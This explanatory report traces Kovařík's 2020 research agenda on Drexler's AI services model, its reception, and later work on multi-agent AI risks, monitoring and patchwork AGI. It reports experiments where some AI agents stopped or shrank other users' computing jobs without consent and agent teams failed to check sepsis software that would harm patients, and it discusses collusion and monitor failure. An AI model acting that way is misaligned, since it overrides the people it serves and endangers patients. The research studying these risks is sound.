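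The teams were less likely to test the assembled sepsis software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Reviewers and a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the whole system's safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with the power to change anyone's code.

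Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard. One could defend a different balance for the news recommender, but hardly for sepsis, where a missed case was fatal. The study is good evidence for Kovařík's belief in system-wide variants, at least for Claude models. As in the house example, the main fault lay in how the parts fit together.

Those teams worked towards shared goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different user to serve, which is relevant to Kovařík's distinction between problems with one human and problems with many. They compared these teams with a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings.

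In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while teams whose members could message one another achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. In larger teams, many agents never acted. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, though the runs in which they did this usually produced more value for the group overall.

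In another setting, personal assistants arranged a shared order or booking. A user's special request nearly always went to the agent that finalised the purchase, but that agent had seen the message before paying only 47–67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73% of the failures, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. The fault here was timing, which Kovařík's simple abstract model leaves out.

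These teams show almost the opposite of emergent agency, since a group of capable agents pursued its common interest less effectively than one agent did. That gives developers a reason to put a single agent in charge of more and more, which Drexler hoped they could avoid. But the coordinator's advantage can depend on how the team's agents are instructed. In a third setting, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic calendar, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time and the coordinator 84.3%. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% when the researchers told their agents to insist on same-day visits, act on information from other callers and book before ending a call.

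## How was the proposal received, and what became of its research programme?

Kovařík's post attracted little attention. It has 30 points from readers' votes on LessWrong and 12 comments, six by Shah, four by Kovařík and two by Michael Dennis. LessWrong lists only one page that links to the post, issue 96 of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*. Readers could also share the Google Doc outside the forum, so these figures may miss some of its influence.

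### Who should work on these problems?

Shah's main objection was that most of the document's research questions were part of the much broader question of how to design a good society that can handle technological development. He saw little in them that was specific to AI or CAIS.

Dennis replied that, for him, this was the main point of CAIS. It turns many AI safety problems into problems of making a good society, including one that consists only of AIs. Researchers can then learn from human societies, which were hard to make work and often failed.

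Shah agreed that people should think about the problems this way, but he didn't see why those people had to be AI researchers. Dennis answered that writing laws, norms and contracts for AI wouldn't be enough. Someone would also have to build AI systems that respond to them as people do, and he thought that this required understanding how AI systems interact.

Contracts are a good example. A builder usually keeps to a contract partly because, if he broke it, a court could take his money and his neighbours would hear about it. An AI service may own nothing, and its developer can replace it with a copy under another name. A lawyer can write a penalty clause for such a service, but someone has to test the service to find out whether the clause changes its behaviour.

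Kovařík suspected that Dennis and Shah had different parts of the system in mind. Dennis seemed to be discussing the parts that are mostly AI, which need AI researchers working with experts in whatever is being automated. Shah seemed to be discussing how the human parts cope with effects of automation such as unemployment, and Kovařík agreed that he wouldn't look to AI researchers for that work. But he counted unwanted agency, spreading errors, correlated failures and the tools-or-agents question as technical problems. He also expected many other problems to need AI researchers once AI had automated the fields those problems came from.

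Kovařík then asked Shah how, if AI never turns into an agent-like AGI, avoiding death and large losses from AI would differ from designing a society that can handle increasing automation. He attached many disclaimers to this question, but it is a good one. If there is no difference, Shah is right that the research programme is about society, but in that world AI safety is about society too.

Shah said he would still look for economists and political theorists to tackle many of the problems, and that he wouldn't call the work technical AI alignment. He rather wished Kovařík had written the document without AI researchers in mind.

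The newsletter had already gone out by then, and Shah apologised for not checking the thread first. In the revised LessWrong version, he conceded that the problems might still be important and added the prevention of correlated errors to his examples. He kept his conclusion that many different fields could best tackle the problems. Correlated errors are an odd example to support that conclusion, because finding out why AI models fail together is AI research.

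Shah's argument works well for unemployment but less well for problems inside the AI parts of the system. Dennis probably went too far in saying that other experts would have no hope. The November 2026 experiments on AI teams give each of them some support. Any manager might have suggested the most reliable remedy, but researchers had to experiment on AI to find out that the other remedies were unreliable.

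### A continuation in Prague

The post suggested four directions for further work: formalise the technical problems, explore the hypotheses in Drexler's report, clarify how tools differ from agents, and connect the subject to existing fields.

The closest continuation of the formal work came from Charles University's Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak announced in 2022. Parts of CAIS inspired one of its projects, on ecosystems of AI services that vary in power, specialisation and agency, where no service is powerful enough to take over the whole ecosystem. The group wanted to know whether competition would make services more alike, and how harmful patterns could begin to pursue goals of their own.

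Another project concerned agents made of other agents. Game theory describes relations between agents on the same level, such as two rival companies. The group wanted equally good mathematics for the relation between a company and its employees, where each side can change what the other does. Existing theories tend to cover only one direction, such as how individual preferences add up to a collective one. The new mathematics would help with Kovařík's question of whether a whole system of services is an agent, but according to the announcement it was still missing.

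The group also questioned the assumption in Kovařík's simple abstract model that each person $h$ has a single utility $U_h$. The group's own toy model treats a person as several parts $p_i$ that want different things, together with a rule $\Sigma$, such as voting, that combines them. In this model, a client who wants both a large kitchen and a small bill has no single $U_h$ until someone chooses the rule. The group worried that an AI might try to make its client more consistent to serve them better, which could be dangerous.

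One commenter objected that the relation between developers and a single AI is far more difficult and lethal than any other, so work on the rest of the system misses the main danger. The group put significant weight on the possibility that these problems interact strongly, in which case nobody can solve one while ignoring the others. A very persuasive AI, for example, would affect politics as well as its users.

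The group's announcement thanks Chris van Merwijk, another of Kovařík's 2020 collaborators, and credits Drexler, but it doesn't mention Kovařík's post.

### Is there a good reason to build an AGI agent?

Kovařík wanted researchers to map the hypotheses in Drexler's report and formalise some of them. His example came from section 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value".

In that section of the Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler considers two reasons why AGI agents might be almost unavoidable: self-improving AI might turn into them, or they might be too useful to resist. He rejects both, arguing that automated research and services that develop new services would make such agents unnecessary. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or caring for a patient. In Drexler's view, economic and military competition reward those results, while the desire for an AI with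 open-ended aims of its own comes mainly from curiosity and old ambitions.

Yet he concedes at the end of the section that people will probably build AGI unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to, and that advanced services would make AGI easier to build. So building an AGI agent would not disprove the claim. Testing the claim means comparing what such an agent is worth with what services could do instead.

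It also means deciding who has to find the value compelling. Suppose, using numbers invented for this report, that an AGI agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than services, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs the world $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, ten times the gain. But if the company can lose at most its own value of $2 billion, its expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it does better with the agent. Drexler's claim would then hold for society as a whole but not for the company making the decision.

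Large language models raised a different difficulty. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, developers train one general model at great expense and then adapt it cheaply to translation, programming or medical questions. Training a separate system from scratch for each task would be very wasteful.

Some of Drexler's readers concluded that his report missed something crucial. Only a few companies can afford to build the best general models, so an economy of many services may depend on a few suppliers. A flaw in one model may then appear in every service built on it. Automation could also come more suddenly, because a model general enough for one difficult job may be nearly ready for hundreds of others.

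Readers disagreed in 2023 about whether the many copies of one model were more like a collection of services or a single agent. The copies look like one agent because they have the same training and no rival factions. But copies of GPT-4 answered separate requests and didn't work together towards any long-term goal. Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than systems of task-focused agents, though he thought developers would probably build unitary ones.

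As of late 2026, a few companies supply the strongest general models, which people use as agents that often finish software tasks a skilled person would need a day or more to do. Drexler nonetheless argues in his recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that AI has moved in the direction he expected. He says that systems with many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" products organise work on tasks instead of pursuing their own goals. To support the first claim, he quotes an article from February 2024, which is weak evidence about AI today.

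Still, agents that finish a job and report back don't refute section 12. Drexler always counted agents with bounded tasks as services, and his claim concerned self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. General ability has turned out to be very valuable, contrary to the picture of separate specialists, but it is less clear that open-ended goals add anything. One test would be whether customers pay more for an AI that tries to increase a company's profits indefinitely than for one that does the jobs its managers choose.

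*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* is sympathetic to Drexler but lists several questions that he says little about, including when people would want agents and what follows from the trend towards very large models.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of superintelligent AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in July 2022 that dividing AI into services only avoids the hard problem. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point start extending rapidly to new areas, but its alignment won't. If developers try to split such a system into services, he argued, either they fail to capture the heart of intelligence and the services don't matter, or one service contains enough AGI to bring back the whole alignment problem. Soares wrote this as a dialogue with an "imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one.

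He was also concerned that, even if the services were safe, someone else's undivided AI could become powerful and end the world before people could use the services to prevent it.

When a later forum discussion quoted the objection, Drexler replied that he doesn't assume that intelligence must be limited. He argued that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to collude under conditions that developers can easily arrange, such as giving them different knowledge and roles. Another critic raised the problem of timing, and Drexler answered that AI with focused abilities could help people design and build strong physical defences before a hostile AI was ready to act.

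Drexler has since described in more detail how people could use very capable AI. In *The Open Agency Model*, he recommends "open agencies" instead of opaque, unitary agents for important tasks. In such an agency, as *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains, several AI models propose competing plans, and people choose among them with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out bounded parts of the plan, while others monitor the results. Human institutions already build spacecraft in much this way, although nobody involved understands the whole project.

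Drexler answers the objection that AI services must be weak. He is less convincing about the danger inside a single service. A very capable planner could be the part that contains "enough AGI", and other services can restrain it only if they don't share its flaws. Checkers built on a few similar general models often share flaws. His answer about timing depends on people paying for defences before they can see the threat, and no arrangement of AI services guarantees that they will.

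However, the objection weakens the case for services as a plan for avoiding AGI more than it weakens Kovařík's research programme, because researchers can study how services depend on one another even if one of them turns out to be an AGI agent. Drexler has said that he never proposed CAIS as a solution to alignment.

### From services to multi-agent risks

Kovařík expected many problems with AI services to be automated versions of problems that other fields already study. He hoped that people who knew both AI risk and another field could stop alignment researchers from reinventing existing work and pass new problems to the people best placed to solve them. Shah's advice was similar. Kovařík thought AI ethics was an especially promising field, but he warned that a clumsy approach could put its researchers off, so only experienced communicators should contact them.

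Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, made many such connections. Their report has 44 authors from about 30 institutions. It discusses AI safety, governance and ethics together, and it recommends learning from the regulation of financial markets. Kovařík, Kulveit and Gavenčiak are among its 12 major contributors, and Michael Dennis, presumably the commenter, is one of its 13 advisers. (Nisarg Shah, another major contributor, is a different person from Rohin Shah.)

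The report describes three ways groups of AI agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals don't cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when two sellers' pricing programs both keep prices high. The report also lists seven risk factors for these failures. The table compares its categories with the risks that Kovařík and Shah named in 2020.

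| Risk named in 2020 | Closest category in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Errors that spread | Network effects: error propagation |
| Correlated failures | Network effects: homogeneity and correlated failures |
| Emergent agency | Emergent agency: new capabilities or goals |
| Blackmail | Conflict: coercion; commitment and trust: extortion |
| Side-channel attacks | Multi-agent security, in part |
| Changes in the environment, system or users | Destabilising dynamics, in part |
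| Poor maintenance | No direct match |
| Unemployment | No direct match |

The first four rows match closely, and the shared authors could have carried ideas from one list to the other. But such a resemblance could easily arise without any influence. For example, on compounding errors, Hammond and colleagues cite earlier research on cascading failures in networks and on the 2010 "flash crash" in the American stock market. They also cite Drexler's 2019 report as one of several safety proposals that implicitly involve many agents.

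Kovařík also began with tasks and asked how services accomplish them, while Hammond and colleagues begin with agents and their goals. The example of the house with seven correct features out of ten does not fit easily into their three kinds of failure, because neither service was trying to cooperate or compete with the other. It fits their risk factors better, since these include differences in what each agent knows.

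### General intelligence spread across a network

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to Drexler's original idea. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could have a second search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, and then combine the results. They expect economic pressure towards such systems because the best general model is too expensive for most tasks.

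They name CAIS as a precedent, which documents Drexler's influence. They also cite Hammond and colleagues on the risks, and Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier worked on both the paper and the earlier report. The case for Kovařík's influence rests on shared people and themes.

One of those themes is the hybrid system. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people may supply abilities that a network of agents lacks, but they recognise that nearly any AI looks generally intelligent if a capable person is helping it. They would still count the network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. This condition sets a boundary that Kovařík's broad class of hybrid systems lacked.

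A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing, because developers usually test one system at a time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of their members can solve alone. They also propose keeping agents apart from the open internet and critical infrastructure, in a controlled market that would use rules, reputations and insurance to reward good behaviour. The market would be one of four layers of protection, along with the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation. These layers work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

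The proposal resembles the society of AIs that Dennis had in mind. It would need AI researchers as well as Shah's economists, because an economist could design the insurance but an AI researcher would have to work out whether a group of agents had become generally intelligent.

The case for a patchwork has weakened in one respect. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not yet manage software tasks longer than about three hours, but the best models have since passed that limit by a wide margin. The more a single model can do, the less reason there is to expect AGI to appear first in a network. The argument from cost still holds, because companies have little reason to pay for the most capable model to do simple work such as sorting invoices.

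*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up the patchwork hypothesis and makes detecting such networks a goal of its monitoring scheme. It also argues for studying whole systems even if the hypothesis is wrong, because a single AGI would still have to deal with other agents, people and institutions, and testing each agent alone wouldn't show that the combination was safe.
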